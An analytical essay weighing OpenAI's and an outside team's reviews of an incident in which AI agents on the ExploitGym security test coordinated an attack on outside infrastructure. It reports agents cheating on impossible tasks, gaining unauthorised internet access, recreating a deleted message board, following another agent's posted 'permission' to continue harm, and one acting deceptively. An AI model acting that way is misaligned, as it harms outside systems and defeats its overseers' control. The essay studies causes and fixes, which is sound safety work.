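The evidence about impossible tasks is fairly strong. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

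This is still a correlation. Unsolved tasks may also keep agents working longer, giving them more time to find the board. Working longer would then be a step between the impossible task and the attack, rather than a rival explanation. OpenAI could separate the two by giving agents the same impossible tasks with different time limits.

"Impossible" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that no model has solved a task or that the task can't be solved as its designers intended. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that about 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended weakness, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. One likely reason is that OpenAI's scorer accepted answers obtained in other ways, so models could "solve" some of these tasks. A company that removed only the 198 unsolved tasks might leave in many that still encourage agents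 to cheat.

The message board is harder to assess as a cause. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the messages that agents had left there. Two days later, other agents had started a new board. Deleting the messages was not enough to prevent the attack, but this doesn't show that communication was unimportant. The agents could replace the board, much as the robot in Ko's example had a drive that took over when somebody repaired its brakes. "Removing the message board" can mean erasing its contents or preventing agents from communicating at all, and only the first had happened.

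Messages from other agents seem to have strongly influenced whether an agent joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it should not harm outside systems and paused, then continued when another agent posted permission. Other agents refused to take part. But all the runs that Wijk and colleagues studied came from searches for signs of the message board or the attack. Without a comparison group of agents that never found the board, they couldn't measure how much it changed an agent's behaviour.

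After the incident, OpenAI ran a new version of the test and found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls the results preliminary, and the experiment changed the instructions and software together, so it can't show which of them mattered. OpenAI also believes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so this doesn't show what the monitors it had in July would have caught.

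The evidence about training is weaker, although training may be the most important cause for future models. OpenAI found that complex cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also found cases where this behaviour was rewarded. This makes it plausible that training strengthened the behaviour, but OpenAI has not reported training a comparable model without those rewards. Wijk and colleagues mention that the agents had learned to collaborate in training, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the reviewers could not investigate this. OpenAI gives the same explanation in more detail, so the two reviews are compatible on this point, although OpenAI's covers earlier causes.

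### Who chose the questions

OpenAI had an interest in calling the incident rare and unexpected, and parts of its own account make that less convincing. The combination of events that led to Hugging Face may have been rare, but several of those events were not. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents use a message board and gain unauthorised internet access. In late June, staff who investigated an alert advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May.

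OpenAI asked the outside investigators to add the last question in their review, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. This directed their attention to a test that other people had designed. The question was reasonable, and the figures for unsolved tasks support the investigators' answer. But OpenAI didn't ask for a matching question about its training methods, and an investigator's list of questions can shape the findings just as an accident manual can.

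OpenAI's review is the broader of the two, and it discloses so much about the company's training, missing safeguards and slow response that self-protection was probably not its only aim. The outside review is more independent on the points it covers. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for it, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and suggested changes to its emphasis and tone. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the text.

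The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, do much of the analysis. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, and a second analysis suggested that the agent might have thought it had approval. A reviewer that accepts an agent's own view of events will tend to report misunderstandings as causes where a more sceptical reviewer would report deception.

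The two reviews support different repairs. OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its tests, extended its monitoring and written clearer rules for stopping a run. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. OpenAI's plan is consistent with this view, since it tries to change the agents' behaviour as well as their surroundings. However, only the security measures can work without a correct explanation of why the agents behaved as they did.

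One reader of the online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for its restrictive terms of access. The reader wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, and suggested the law might have to require this after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's outline of a fuller investigation. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes, which METR thinks could take weeks or months.
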